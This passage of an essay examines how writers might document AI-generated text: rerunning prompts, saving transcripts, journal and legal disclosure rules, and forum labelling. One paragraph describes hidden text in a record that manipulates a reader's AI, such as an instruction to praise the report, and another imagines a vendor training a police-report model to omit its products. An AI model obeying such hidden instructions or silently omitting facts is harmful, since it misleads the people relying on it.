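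That control doesn't make the model's judgment steadier. Liu ran Qwen3-32B on a local machine, and it was by far the least consistent of the four models. Deterministic software would have given Liu the same conclusion every time, but only by repeating one sample from a very wide range of possible answers. Changing a comma in the prompt might have reversed the conclusion. Someone who gets identical words from such a setup should still try a few other seeds before relying on the conclusion.

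The table assumes that the writer has published the exact prompt and every setting that the system allows.

| Setup | Same words | Same claims | Same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, deterministic software, no web search | Yes, with the same seed, chip and software version | Yes, with the same seed | Yes |
| Open-weight model, ordinary software, no web search | Unreliable, even at temperature zero | Often, if the question is clear and the model is good at it | Yes, very nearly |
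| Closed model with a fixed version, through a developer's interface | No, except for very short texts | Often, if the prompt settles the main choices | Yes, until the company retires the version |
| Closed model in a chat application | No | Less often, because of memory and unseen instructions | Only roughly |
| Any model that searches the live web | No | Some, often from different sources | Only while the search results stay similar |
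| Retired closed model | No | No | No |

Most people who publish generated text use a chat application, often with web search, so their readers can expect a rerun to produce a related text with some of the same claims. Once the company retires the model, readers can't rerun the prompt, and any drafts the writer kept are the only direct evidence of what else the model might have produced.

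## What a full record would contain and what it costs to publish

Readers who can't rerun a prompt depend on whatever record of the process survives. For a text from a closed model, that record is usually split among the writer, the application and the model company.

| Part of the record | Who has it | What the writer can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts as typed | Writer and application | All of them, if the writer saved them in time |
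| Stored instructions and memory | Writer's computer or the application | The files, and whatever the application shows of its memory |
| Prompts that a model rewrote | Application | Only what the application displays |
| System prompt | Application or model company | The part that the company has made public |
| Model version | Model company | A fixed identifier, or only a product name |
| Settings | Application | Those that the application shows |
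| Web pages the model opened | Search service and the pages' owners | Titles, addresses and short quotations |
| The model's reasoning | Model company | A summary at most |
| Drafts and edits | Writer | All of them, if the writer kept them |

Writers often can't disclose exactly what a model read on the web, even though the pages are public, because they can't see it themselves. Anthropic's *Web search tool* sends developers the content of each search result in encrypted form. They can read the title, the address and up to 150 characters of a passage that the model cites. In newer versions, Claude writes code that filters the results first, so the model may receive only a small part of a listed page.

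Reasoning is even harder to get. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, developers who use this system to research and write reports get summaries of its reasoning only if they request them.

### Panickssery's missing prompts

Panickssery wanted to publish his prompts but could find only five of eleven. He had produced the reports with Claude Code, which runs Claude as an agent on the user's computer and saves a transcript of each session there. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it deletes each transcript after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. That may be how he lost the other six, though he doesn't give a reason. In July 2026, dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* described users who had lost conversations this way without warning.

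Willison (2025) recommended raising the log retention limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. His own logs took up 379 megabytes, compared with about one for a long novel in plain text. Anthropic may also keep a prompt for longer than the writer does. It retains data from consumer accounts for five years if users let it use that data to improve its models.

Even the five prompts that Panickssery recovered are incomplete. Each starts with "/new-project", a stored command for setting up a report, and he didn't publish the instructions it sends to the model.

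Panickssery's own prompts contain slips such as "releevant" and "probably cause" (for "probable cause"), so readers can be fairly confident that a person typed them. The six specifications that Claude wrote have no such signs. The one for a report on classical education includes an instruction to build on "Clark and Jain's critique". Panickssery may have read Clark and Jain and mentioned them in his lost prompt, or Claude may have added them. Readers can't tell which, so they can't use the reference to judge how well he knew the subject.

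### Which layer counts as the source

Migdał (2026), in *Vibe coding needs git blame*, asks a similar question about software. If someone describes a program in English and a model translates the description into Python, is the source code the English or the Python? Normally, a person writes the source code and other software converts it into the program that runs. Saving the source is enough because the same source gives the same program, or very nearly. The same prompt can produce quite different programs, so Migdał concludes that prompts are best treated as notes on what the programmer intended.

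A generated text can have more than two layers. OpenAI's *Deep research* describes a ChatGPT feature in which one model asks the user about the request, then rewrites the request and answers as a longer prompt for the model that does the research. OpenAI also gives developers sample instructions for the rewriting step, which tell the model to request tables wherever they would help and to prefer official websites. A report made this way may therefore be full of tables that the user never asked for.

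Wageningen University & Research (WUR), in the Netherlands, wants its researchers to publish both the original prompt and the rewritten one when an image generator rewrites a prompt. In WUR's *How to document your GenAI use?*, the sample user prompt asks for "fruits and vegetables which are commonly grown in the Netherlands". The rewritten prompt lists apples, carrots, oranges and several others, although oranges aren't commonly grown there. The rewriting introduced this mistake, but someone who saw only the user's prompt would blame the image model.

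Readers therefore need the words the writer typed to learn what the writer thought, and the last prompt before the text to trace a mistake. Panickssery's six specifications help trace mistakes but are weak evidence of what he thought. A writer who has room for only one of the two should print what they typed and mention that a model expanded it.

### How long a record gets

Suppose an agent reads 40 web pages of 5,000 tokens each to write a report of 2,000 words. It takes in

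40 × 5,000 = 200,000 tokens.

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so that is roughly 150,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person could read the report in 8 minutes but would need 10 hours for the pages.

The number of tokens on the writer's bill may be much larger. An agent usually sends the whole session back to the model at each step. If it opens the pages one at a time, the model processes the first page 40 times, the second 39 times, and so on, for a total of

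5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100,000 tokens.

Companies reduce the cost by caching, which means reusing work already done on repeated text. A published record only has to include each page once, so you can't work out its length from the bill.

Google estimates that for a typical report its agent makes about 80 searches, uses 250,000 input tokens (50 to 70 percent of them cached) and produces about 60,000 output tokens, at a total cost of one to three dollars. The Deep Research reports that Pykälä and Kaski compared were typically about 7,000 tokens long. Most of the output tokens must therefore be something other than the report, presumably reasoning, search queries and code.

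A record can be worth publishing even if only a few people open it. Hardly anyone will spend 10 hours reading the background to an 8-minute report, but a journalist, a rival campaigner or someone named in the report might search the record for a single claim and tell other readers what they find.

A reader's own AI could read the whole record. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the agent accepts up to 1,048,576 input tokens, enough for five records of this size. A reader could ask whether any of the 40 pages describes a town where a driving charge failed. A new web search wouldn't answer this, because it wouldn't show what the writer's model found and left out.

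The reader would then be relying on a second model, which might make the same mistakes as the first or be tricked by hidden text in the record. Google warns that a malicious file can contain hidden text to manipulate its agent's output. A writer who copies 40 web pages into a record could include such text unknowingly, and a dishonest writer could add a hidden instruction to praise the report.

### What writers may want to withhold

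Migdał points out that prompts may contain passwords or personal data. A Claude Code transcript can contain much more, because it records everything that passes through one of the program's tools. Anthropic lists file contents, command output and pasted text, all stored unencrypted. If someone asks for help with one figure in a payroll spreadsheet, the transcript may include every colleague's salary.

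Some material isn't the writer's to publish. A journalist may have given the model an interview with a source who was promised anonymity. The 40 web pages belong to other people, and republishing them in full would often require the owners' permission. Listing only their titles and addresses avoids this, but the pages may later change or disappear.

Writers may also want to protect their methods. Someone who has spent months refining the prompt for a paid newsletter would be giving it to every competitor by publishing it. But Migdał thinks programmers gain a great deal from seeing how their colleagues prompt models. Both effects are real, so whether publishing is worthwhile depends on who would copy the prompt and whether the writer earns a living from it.

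Embarrassment is a smaller drawback but probably a common one. According to Migdał, people type prompts as a stream of consciousness, full of typos, and are ruder to models than to colleagues. Some also feel that using a model makes their work look less earned, and many communities automatically reject work made with AI. A writer who discloses AI use may therefore do worse than one who says nothing. In a poll by Gergely Orosz that Migdał cites, 49 percent of developers loved the idea of showing prompts to code reviewers and 24 percent hated it. Prose writers might well be less enthusiastic, because they would have to show their prompts to strangers.

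### Redaction, summaries and links

Redaction addresses some of these problems. Migdał compares it to programmers tidying up a messy series of changes before making it public. Entire, a program that saves programmers' sessions with AI agents alongside their code, automatically removes the passwords and access keys it detects, though its makers call this "best-effort". The writer still has to read the transcript before publishing it, because software can often recognize an access key by its format but is much worse at recognizing that a sentence about a neighbor's debts is private.

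A writer who can cut a password from a published prompt could also remove an instruction to leave out failures. If the writer marks each cut with its length and a reason, such as "private email, 120 words", readers will know that something is missing, though they still have to trust the reason.

A summary saves readers' attention. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors that they can be more open by including their prompts if these were few or short, and that for longer sessions a summary of the prompts and the help they got is enough. But a summary can leave out the sentence that mattered most, as it easily could have in Liu's experiment on investment returns. For most articles, a sensible compromise is to print the opening prompt word for word and summarize the later requests for small changes.

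Copying the prompts from the transcript is safer than relying on the model to reconstruct them. *Stay traceable*, a guide from the academic publisher Frontiers, offers a ready-made prompt that asks the model to list the final prompts verbatim at the end, but it also warns that models progressively "forget" earlier instructions in long conversations. Frontiers' more useful advice is to record what the writer verified, which a transcript wouldn't show. Frontiers doesn't expect anyone to be able to reproduce the output exactly.

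A link to the transcript takes up almost no space, and readers can ignore it. But WUR advises against linking to the conversation in the chat application, because the link stops working if the account holder deletes the conversation. It suggests saving the conversation as a PDF or Word document instead. It also tells researchers to copy only significant changes.

The writer can also keep the record private and show it to someone with a good reason to ask. Entire lets programmers with a public project store their transcripts in a separate private location. A newspaper could do the same and let an editor examine the record after a complaint. Ordinary readers would see less, but the newspaper wouldn't have to publish its sources' names or 40 copied articles.

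### Human co-authors

In a note to a paper he produced with ChatGPT, the communication scholar David Gunkel suggested that work with a model is harder to document than work with a person. He described a process of prompts, responses and revisions, and said that collaborators' contributions can be impossible to separate, especially when one of them is a language model.

Basbøll thinks Gunkel has this backwards. In *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT*, he points out that two human co-authors may talk for months or years without recording anything, while a writer can document every step of working with a model. His own record of the sleep essay is a good example. A transcript won't capture why the writer preferred one draft, or an idea from the model that the writer remembered and used a month later. But the same is true of conversations with a colleague,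 which usually aren't recorded.

Basbøll's complaint about Gunkel is that nobody takes responsibility for an unspecified part of the paper. Human co-authors can't separate their contributions either, which is why each of them answers for the whole. Basbøll doesn't conclude that writers should have to document their use of AI, and he has doubts about journals that require it. A complete transcript wouldn't have satisfied him, because it would have shown readers which sentences ChatGPT wrote but not whether Gunkel stood behind them.

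### What programmers have tried

The obvious place for programmers to put a record is the commit message, a short note explaining each change they save. In July 2026 Diomidis Spinellis, in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposed a standard set of lines to add to these messages. They record the tool and the model, a summary of the task, the prompts in order, the number of tokens and what the AI did, such as fixing a bug or reviewing code. Other lines hold the model's responses and reasoning, but he expects people to omit these often.

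In Spinellis's example, someone asks OpenAI's Codex to "Add a small space below the title" and then to "Increase the space". To carry out these ten words of instructions, the model processed about 476,000 input tokens, including cached text. The record fits in about a dozen lines because Spinellis prints the prompts and short replies and only counts the rest.

He says such records can help a company find the cause of a fault long after someone wrote the code, and then find other code with the same problem. Reviewers can also use them to decide where to look, since people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. Similarly, if a magazine discovered that a model had invented a source in one article, it could use its records to check every other article written with that model and a similar prompt.

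Software projects differ in how much disclosure they ask for. In a sample policy from Scientific Python, one line beginning "Assisted-by" names the tool and the model. Web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, allows contributors to use AI, and its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* encourages them to describe how they used it if it was a significant part of their work. OpenClaw goes further and asks for prompts or session logs "if possible (super helpful!)". It is a very large project, with about 388,000 stars (user bookmarks), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

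The programming language Rust has stricter rules, mainly to save its reviewers' time. The project had 1,281 proposed changes awaiting a decision when Nelson (2026) explained the rules in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Contributors must disclose generated code, but nobody except the author has to read any model's output. Requiring transcripts could make the shortage of time worse, because long ones would add to the reviewers' reading. But prompts can also save time. Linux reviewers may suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code line by line, and an editor could tell a writer to ask the model for towns where the charge failed.

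The company Entire makes software that automates the full record by saving every prompt, response and tool call. Techstackups reports that Thomas Dohmke, the former chief executive of GitHub, launched the company in February 2026 with $60 million from investors. In *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, Danjou admires the engineering but finds several gaps. By default, anyone who can read the code can also read the transcripts. The store of transcripts grows indefinitely, and a change can lose its link to the transcript when programmers combine several commits into one.

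The software also measures who wrote what, by saving a copy of the code each time the programmer submits a prompt. Anything that changed since the agent last finished must be the programmer's work. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines, the programmer added 25 and modified 10, and the agent's share is

150 / (150 + 25) ≈ 85.7%.

The 10 modified lines don't affect the result. This would be a serious flaw in a measure for prose, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. For an article, showing the edits is better than publishing a percentage.

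Records are probably more useful in software than in most writing. Unlike newsletter readers, who rarely need to repair what they read, the readers of a commit message are often colleagues who will have to repair the code, perhaps years later, and it helps them to know what the code's author wanted.

### Embedding the history in a post

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted tools that would let people embed generated text in a post so that any reader could see the prompt or conversation behind it. He hoped readers would look at the output together and be curious about why the model gave that answer, instead of treating it as part of the poster's own reasoning. One worry was that a built-in feature for generated text would encourage people to post more of it.

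*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes a simpler version that LessWrong introduced in March 2026. Authors can put generated text in a separate block whose header names the model. This labels part of a post but records much less than the history Habryka had in mind.

Embedding works best when the generated part is easy to separate from the rest. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who commented on the new editor, dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. A complete history of such a post would include the recording, the samples and his edits, and the embedded block might be the whole post. Nanda would rather choose from a range of tags that show how much a model contributed.

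### One paragraph disclosed at three levels

The newsletter's paragraph about a driving charge can serve as a model for other writers. The names, sources and details below are invented.

> Towns that introduced a charge saw traffic fall within a year, and their shops lost little trade. Our council should adopt one.

**One line**

> Claude Fable 5.2 wrote this paragraph. Joan Hart prompted, edited and partly checked it.

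A reader of this line would have no idea that one town had given up its charge. The longer account mentions it.

**One paragraph**

> I asked Claude Fable 5.2 to find out what happened in towns that introduced a driving charge, including any where it failed, and to write a short paragraph on whether our council should adopt one. I also gave it a private email from a shop owner who opposes the charge. I ran the prompt twice. The first draft recommended a six-month trial, and I used the second. I cut a sentence about Marsh End, which ended its charge after eleven shops closed, because most of them had announced their closure before the charge began. I checked the claim about traffic for one town out of two, and read only a summary of the survey behind the claim about shops. Joan Hart

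**Full record**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | November 20, 2026 |
| Application and model | Claude app; "Claude Fable 5.2", the name shown in the app |
| Settings | Web search on; memory off; everything else at the default |
| Stored instructions | "Use British spelling." |
| Prompt, word for word | "Find out what happened in towns that introduced a driving charge, including any where it failed. Then write a short paragraph on whether our council should adopt one. Take account of the email below." |
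| Material supplied | One email from a shop owner who opposes the charge; about 120 words, withheld because it is private |
| Attempts | Two, with the same prompt. The first draft, which recommended a six-month trial, is in the transcript. |
| Sources the model cited | Alderwick council, review of its charge (I read it). Alderwick traders' survey (I read the summary). Pelham Cross council, traffic counts (I didn't open them). *Marsh End Gazette*, report on the end of the town's charge (I read it). |
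| Draft used | "Towns that introduced a charge saw traffic fall within a year, and their shops lost little trade. Marsh End ended its charge after eleven of its shops closed. Our council should adopt one." |
| My edits | I cut the second sentence. The *Gazette* reports that most of the shops had announced their closure before the charge began. |
| What I checked | Traffic fell in Alderwick. I didn't check Pelham Cross. |
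| Not available to me | The full system prompt, the model's full reasoning, and the web pages as the model received them |
| Transcript | PDF linked below the article, with the email blacked out |

For a longer article, the writer can use the same rows and move the drafts and the list of sources to the linked file. The rows for edits and checks should stay with the article, since the transcript doesn't contain them.

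## Where labels, prompts or drafts are already required

Some writers already have to disclose or keep parts of a record like Joan Hart's, though no law or journal requires one as full. Some medical journals ask researchers for their prompts, and police departments in California have to keep the first draft a model writes. In Britain, a government department released a minister's ChatGPT conversations because a journalist asked for them.

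### Journals

The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) began asking for prompts within months of ChatGPT's release. Its paper *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023) recommends that authors who use a chatbot to draft new text say so in the acknowledgments and give all the prompts that produced it. Authors who use one to analyze data, report results or write code should give the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool and its version. This is meant to let other scientists replicate the work and detect falsification. The date is useful because a company can change a model without changing its name.

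These recommendations bind authors only if a journal adopts them. The Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head & Neck Surgery's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the passage on analysis almost word for word. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks for less. Its new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, announced in January (ICMJE, 2026), tells authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells them to describe, in both the cover letter and the paper, how they used it. Neither page mentions prompts. ICMJE is concerned that AI can produce wrong or biased text that sounds authoritative, so a human has to answer for it. Authors who hide their use of AI may face a finding of misconduct.

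The editors of *Science* banned generated text in January 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, they lifted the ban that November but required "the full prompt used in the production of the work", along with the tool and version. They may since have dropped the prompt requirement. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that checks manuscripts for authors, describes the current rules in detail without mentioning it. Under those rules, authors name the model and version in the acknowledgments if it drafted or translated text, and in the methods section if it generated or analyzed data.

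*Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, is less clear. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to describe research uses in the methods section and to add an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. In a separate list of principles, it also requires them to disclose tool versions, dates and prompts. An author who generated one paragraph of an introduction could easily read the main instructions without learning that the publisher might want the prompt.

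The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to publish a statement of which parts AI generated. The journal may also ask for the prompts and outputs so that editors can investigate a doubtful paper.

The *American Journal of Political Science* focuses on model versions and human review. In *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, Reiter and Berinsky (2026) reject "ChatGPT" as too vague and give "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17, OpenAI" as a good example. Authors who didn't record the version give the approximate dates of use instead. They also explain whether a person reviewed the output, and whether that was the lead researcher, an assistant or a specialist. Reiter and Berinsky tell authors to avoid drafting substantial parts of the paper with AI, but don't ask for prompts, even for statistical analysis. That looks like a gap, since adding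 one sentence to Liu's prompts about investment returns greatly changed the models' conclusions.

Journals also disagree about when authors must declare their use of AI. If a researcher asks Claude to correct the grammar in a paper, Springer Nature and the *American Journal of Political Science* require a declaration, but according to Manusights, *Science* does not. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires one once a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or the organization of a passage. It exempts assistive technology that authors use solely because of a disability.

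### Why a model used as an instrument calls for more

Under *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, from a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark, authors acknowledge AI help with writing. If their research uses a model, they must give the dates, the prompts, the order in which they used them and any revisions. According to Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine's *Using AI in Preparing Your Manuscript*, an acknowledgment should give the tool, version, manufacturer and dates, and briefly describe what the AI did and to which parts of the text.

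The difference makes sense because people can check a polished sentence without seeing the prompt. If a model has polished a sentence about a drug trial, readers can compare it with the trial's results, and the author knows what she meant to write. If the model turned "may reduce pain" into "reduces pain", she can catch the change by reading the sentence. Disclosing the prompt "fix the grammar" wouldn't help with either check.

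Now suppose that researchers report that a model diagnosed 77 of 100 scans correctly. Like Grok's apology, that figure depends partly on the prompt, so a reader without the prompt doesn't really know what the researchers measured. They may also have tried several prompts and reported the best. If k equally good prompts each have a true accuracy a, and the researchers test each on n scans, the best score will on average be about

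a + cₖ √(a(1 − a)/n),

where cₖ is the average size of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten prompts, c₁₀ is about 1.54. With a true accuracy of 70 percent and 100 scans, the best of the ten prompts would score about 77 percent by luck alone. This assumes that the prompts lead to independent mistakes. In practice they would often fail on the same scans, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but readers can't estimate it at all unless they know how many prompts the researchers tried.

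MI-CLEAR-LLM is a reporting checklist for studies of how accurately language models perform in health care. Researchers who follow it report the model and version, the exact wording of their prompts, and whether they tested and revised the prompts beforehand. They also report how many times they ran each query, whether each one started a new conversation, and whether the model could have seen the test questions in training. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* applied this checklist and a similar one to 246 studies, 41 percent of which gave their full prompts.

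Drafting a literature review falls between polishing and measurement, because the model may also choose which studies to mention. Poy's essay on Argentine labor history, with its unnamed "analysts", shows how badly a model can do this. Springer Nature puts comparisons of results with existing literature in an "amber" category that requires human verification and disclosure. WAME's request for the prompts behind drafted text is most useful here, because readers could see whether the author had asked for opposing studies.

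### Labelling laws in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure when AI has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Whoever used the model must disclose this, unless the text went through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

If Hart's newsletter appeared in an EU country, this rule would cover her paragraph on the driving charge. But she edited it and put her name to it, so she could probably publish it without even a label. The Act doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, and Hart never opened one of the cited traffic counts. In effect, the law accepts vouching in place of a label, though the vouching is fairly weak because nobody has to show that they checked each claim. A website that published council news straight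 from a model would have to label it.

The rule for publishers has applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment did not change that date. It gave extra time only to companies with AI systems already on the market, to meet their separate duty to mark output in a form that software can detect.

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and cover more text than the EU's rules. Companies that offer text generation have to add a visible notice in certain cases, such as when a chatbot imitates a human writer. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. People who post generated text on a platform must declare it, and the measures have no exemption for edited text like the EU's. A user can ask a company for a copy without the visible notice, but the company then has to keep a log for at least six months.

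Neither law requires anyone to disclose prompts. Both are meant to stop people from mistaking generated content for something else, and a label is enough for that.

### Police reports in California

Police reports can lead to a charge or a prison sentence, and some officers now use software to draft them. The software works from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera, and the officer then reviews and finalizes the draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). The best-known product is Axon's Draft One. Techdirt's *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) reports that an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded that the product seemed deliberately designed to avoid audits. Draft One didn't keep its original drafts, so nobody could later establish which words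 were the officer's.

California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly by AI to say so and to name every AI program that helped produce them. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the AI and which footage the AI processed.

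According to EFF, the draft is kept so that judges, defense lawyers and auditors can see which parts the computer wrote. For example, if a report says that a driver "refused to show his hands" and those words are in the first draft, a lawyer can check whether the software misheard the recording. If the officer added them, she can ask him what he saw. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California State Senate press release that due process requires transparency.

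The law requires departments to keep the software's first draft, but they don't have to publish it. An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have made them keep every draft readily accessible. Under the final law, if an officer has the software produce a second draft and works from that one, the department may delete the second draft. A lawyer could then mistake the software's new wording for the officer's.

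The law doesn't mention prompts either. With a tool that works from camera audio, the officer may have typed very little, and the company wrote most of the instructions. But the law covers only software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it might not cover an officer who typed notes into an ordinary chatbot. Yet in that case the prompt would be the most valuable part of the record, because it would contain the officer's account before the model rewrote it.

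A first draft also can't show how the company selling the software has influenced it. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) points out that these companies often sell other police technology and may prefer reports that omit it or make it look good. He gives license plate readers as an example of a sensitive product, because one maker, Vigilant Solutions, faced controversy over sharing drivers' locations with immigration authorities. If a company trained its model never to mention plate readers, the first draft and the final report would both omit them, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the omission. Stanley is describing an incentive rather than a known case. To investigate a suspected case, a court would need the company's instructions to the model and probably information about its training.

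### A minister's prompts and evidence in court

In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

The act gives people a right to request information that public bodies hold, with some exceptions, and has no special rules for AI. Kyle's department released the exchanges because he had used ChatGPT as a minister, not because he had published anything it wrote. The case shows that prompts can be official records. The act doesn't require ministers to attach prompts to their speeches, and anyone who wants to see one has to know enough to ask for it.

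Courts also treat prompts like other documents. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defense. The judge held that Claude is not a lawyer, that the defendant couldn't expect the exchanges to stay confidential, and that his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over similar material, because it was part of her preparation for the case.

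A court ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in their copyright case against the company. The publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they needed users' prompts as well as the answers. The conversations went to the publishers' lawyers under confidentiality rules and were not made public.

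### When institutions ask for the source

The table compares these rules by what people have to disclose, who can see it and why.

| Rule | What people disclose | Type | Who can see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAME, drafted text | Use of a chatbot and all prompts for new text | Part of the generation record | Readers | Honest credit and responsibility |
| WAME, analysis | Full prompt, date and time, tool, version | Part of the generation record | Readers | Replication and detecting falsification |
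| *Science*, as Manusights describes it | Use, model and version; nothing for language polish | Account of use | Readers and editors | Accountability |
| Springer Nature | Use of AI; one passage adds versions, dates and prompts | Account of use, possibly more | Readers | Trust and accountability |
| ICMJE | Tool, purpose and how authors used it | Account of use | Readers and editors | Human responsibility for errors |
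| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Model, prompts, number of runs, testing of prompts | Most of the generation record | Readers | Judging a measurement |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That AI generated the text, unless an editor is responsible | Label | Readers | Preventing deception |
| China's labelling measures | That AI generated the text | Label, visible or hidden | Readers and platforms | Identifying generated content |
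| California, police reports | AI program, with first draft and log kept on file | Label and part of the generation record | Readers see the label; courts may obtain the rest | Due process |
| British freedom of information law | Prompts and answers that a public body holds | Whatever exists | Anyone who asks, with exceptions | Open government |
| American litigation | Relevant prompts and answers that no privilege protects | Whatever exists | The opposing side | Evidence |

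People most often have to provide more than an account of how they used AI when someone else needs the material to test a claim. For example, another scientist may want to check a measurement, or a defendant may want to challenge a police report. For ordinary prose, institutions usually require only a label or an account of use, along with a person who takes responsibility for the text. Some online forums take a similar approach.

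WAME's rule on drafted text is an exception to this pattern because it requires prompts for prose. It dates from early 2023, when editors had little experience of generated papers, and the newer rules from ICMJE and the *American Journal of Political Science* require less. But Springer Nature's list of principles still includes prompts, so journals haven't all moved in the same direction. The political science journal is an exception of the opposite kind, because it doesn't ask for prompts even when a model has analyzed the data.

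California's law fits only if "source" includes more than the prompt. The footage and the first draft are much better evidence of what happened at a traffic stop than a company's standing instructions. The documents someone needs to test a text depend on how the writer made it, so a rule that always required the prompt would sometimes require the wrong document.

The pattern is also a limited guide to what readers deserve. Editors may have left out prompts because collecting them is a nuisance, not because readers have no claim to them. A newspaper column can influence an election without giving anyone a legal right to see how the columnist produced it.

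### Asking and requiring

In June 2026 the people who set policy for RFCs, the documents that define many of the internet's technical standards, discussed disclosure on their mailing list. One of them stressed that the proposal was about what readers might expect and care about, not about copyright. John Levine replied, "for about the fourth time", that it was fine to ask authors, but he thought a requirement would involve a lot more work, which the group shouldn't take on any time soon.

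Existing rules give a good idea of the work involved in requiring disclosure. An author who misunderstands an editor's question about AI suffers little harm if answering is optional. If hiding AI use can count as misconduct, as it can under ICMJE's rules, authors need to know whether using AI to correct grammar must be disclosed. California's legislators had to define "artificial intelligence", "first draft" and "official report", and their law may still not cover an officer who uses an ordinary chatbot. A requirement also needs a provision for lost records, such as accepting approximate dates, as Reiter and Berinsky do, and someone to deal with complaints.

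Levine's objection is strongest for a large group of volunteers with no staff to investigate anyone. It is weaker when the person who holds the record has a reason to hide it. A police department that was asked but not required to keep its drafts could delete the embarrassing ones, and the defendant could not recover them.

Another participant in the same exchange made a small attempt at disclosure. Brian (2026) had asked ChatGPT about the matter and posted a link to its answer. Levine declined to read it because he would have had to log in, and added that ChatGPT tells people whatever they say is brilliant. Brian apologized, gave his question, and pasted the answer below his signature. The question was whether people want to know if a language model generated what they are reading. Its wording was neutral, which partly answers Levine's complaint. But the answer ends with advice for "a community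 such as the IETF", the body that develops internet standards, and the question doesn't mention the IETF. Either Brian had typed something else earlier in the conversation, or ChatGPT had used stored information about him.

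## Whether disclosures are honest and can be checked

In May 2026 the EA Forum began requiring authors to disclose text that a language model had written. It dropped the rule eight weeks later. Some careful authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, had added notices they didn't need. People posting low-effort generated text had opened with notices claiming that they had substantially edited the post and endorsed it. The notices would have misled readers who trusted them about which authors had taken care.

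The forum now scans each new post with Pangram, the detector Boudry used, and sorts it into one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram being completely accurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can preview the result by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. They can dispute a label by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post with an explanation. The forum doesn't label comments, but it still asks people to mention AI writing in them. LessWrong instead relies on authors to put generated text in its labelled blocks.

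The moderators had already used Pangram to check posts under the old rule and found it "remarkably accurate". They probably seldom had independent proof of who wrote a post, so they may mainly have found that Pangram agreed with their own judgment. An author who appeals also has trouble proving who wrote the post. Dated drafts would help, but someone who wrote a post in one sitting may not have any.

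### The incentive to stay silent

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, the management scholars Schilke and Reimann measured how disclosing AI use affects trust. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop. How often participants used AI themselves made little difference.

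Schilke and Reimann's explanation, quoted in Glessmer's (2025) notes on their paper, is that people expect others to do certain jobs themselves, and a disclosure draws attention to a breach of that expectation. Ober mostly describes people at work, such as a professor grading students or a designer working for a client. Readers of an essay may have weaker expectations, or stronger ones if the essay is about the writer's own life.

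Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use. Let d be the trust a writer loses by disclosing, e the trust lost through exposure, and q the chance of exposure. A writer who cares only about trust does better by staying silent if

qe < d, or q < d/e.

If exposure loses an author twice as much trust as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. A rule without checks barely changes that chance, so it mainly affects people who would feel bad about breaking it. Glessmer reports that Schilke and Reimann recommend making disclosure either voluntary, or mandatory and actually enforced, possibly with detectors. The EA Forum replaced a weakly enforced duty to disclose with automatic checks and no duty, which takes the decision away from the author.

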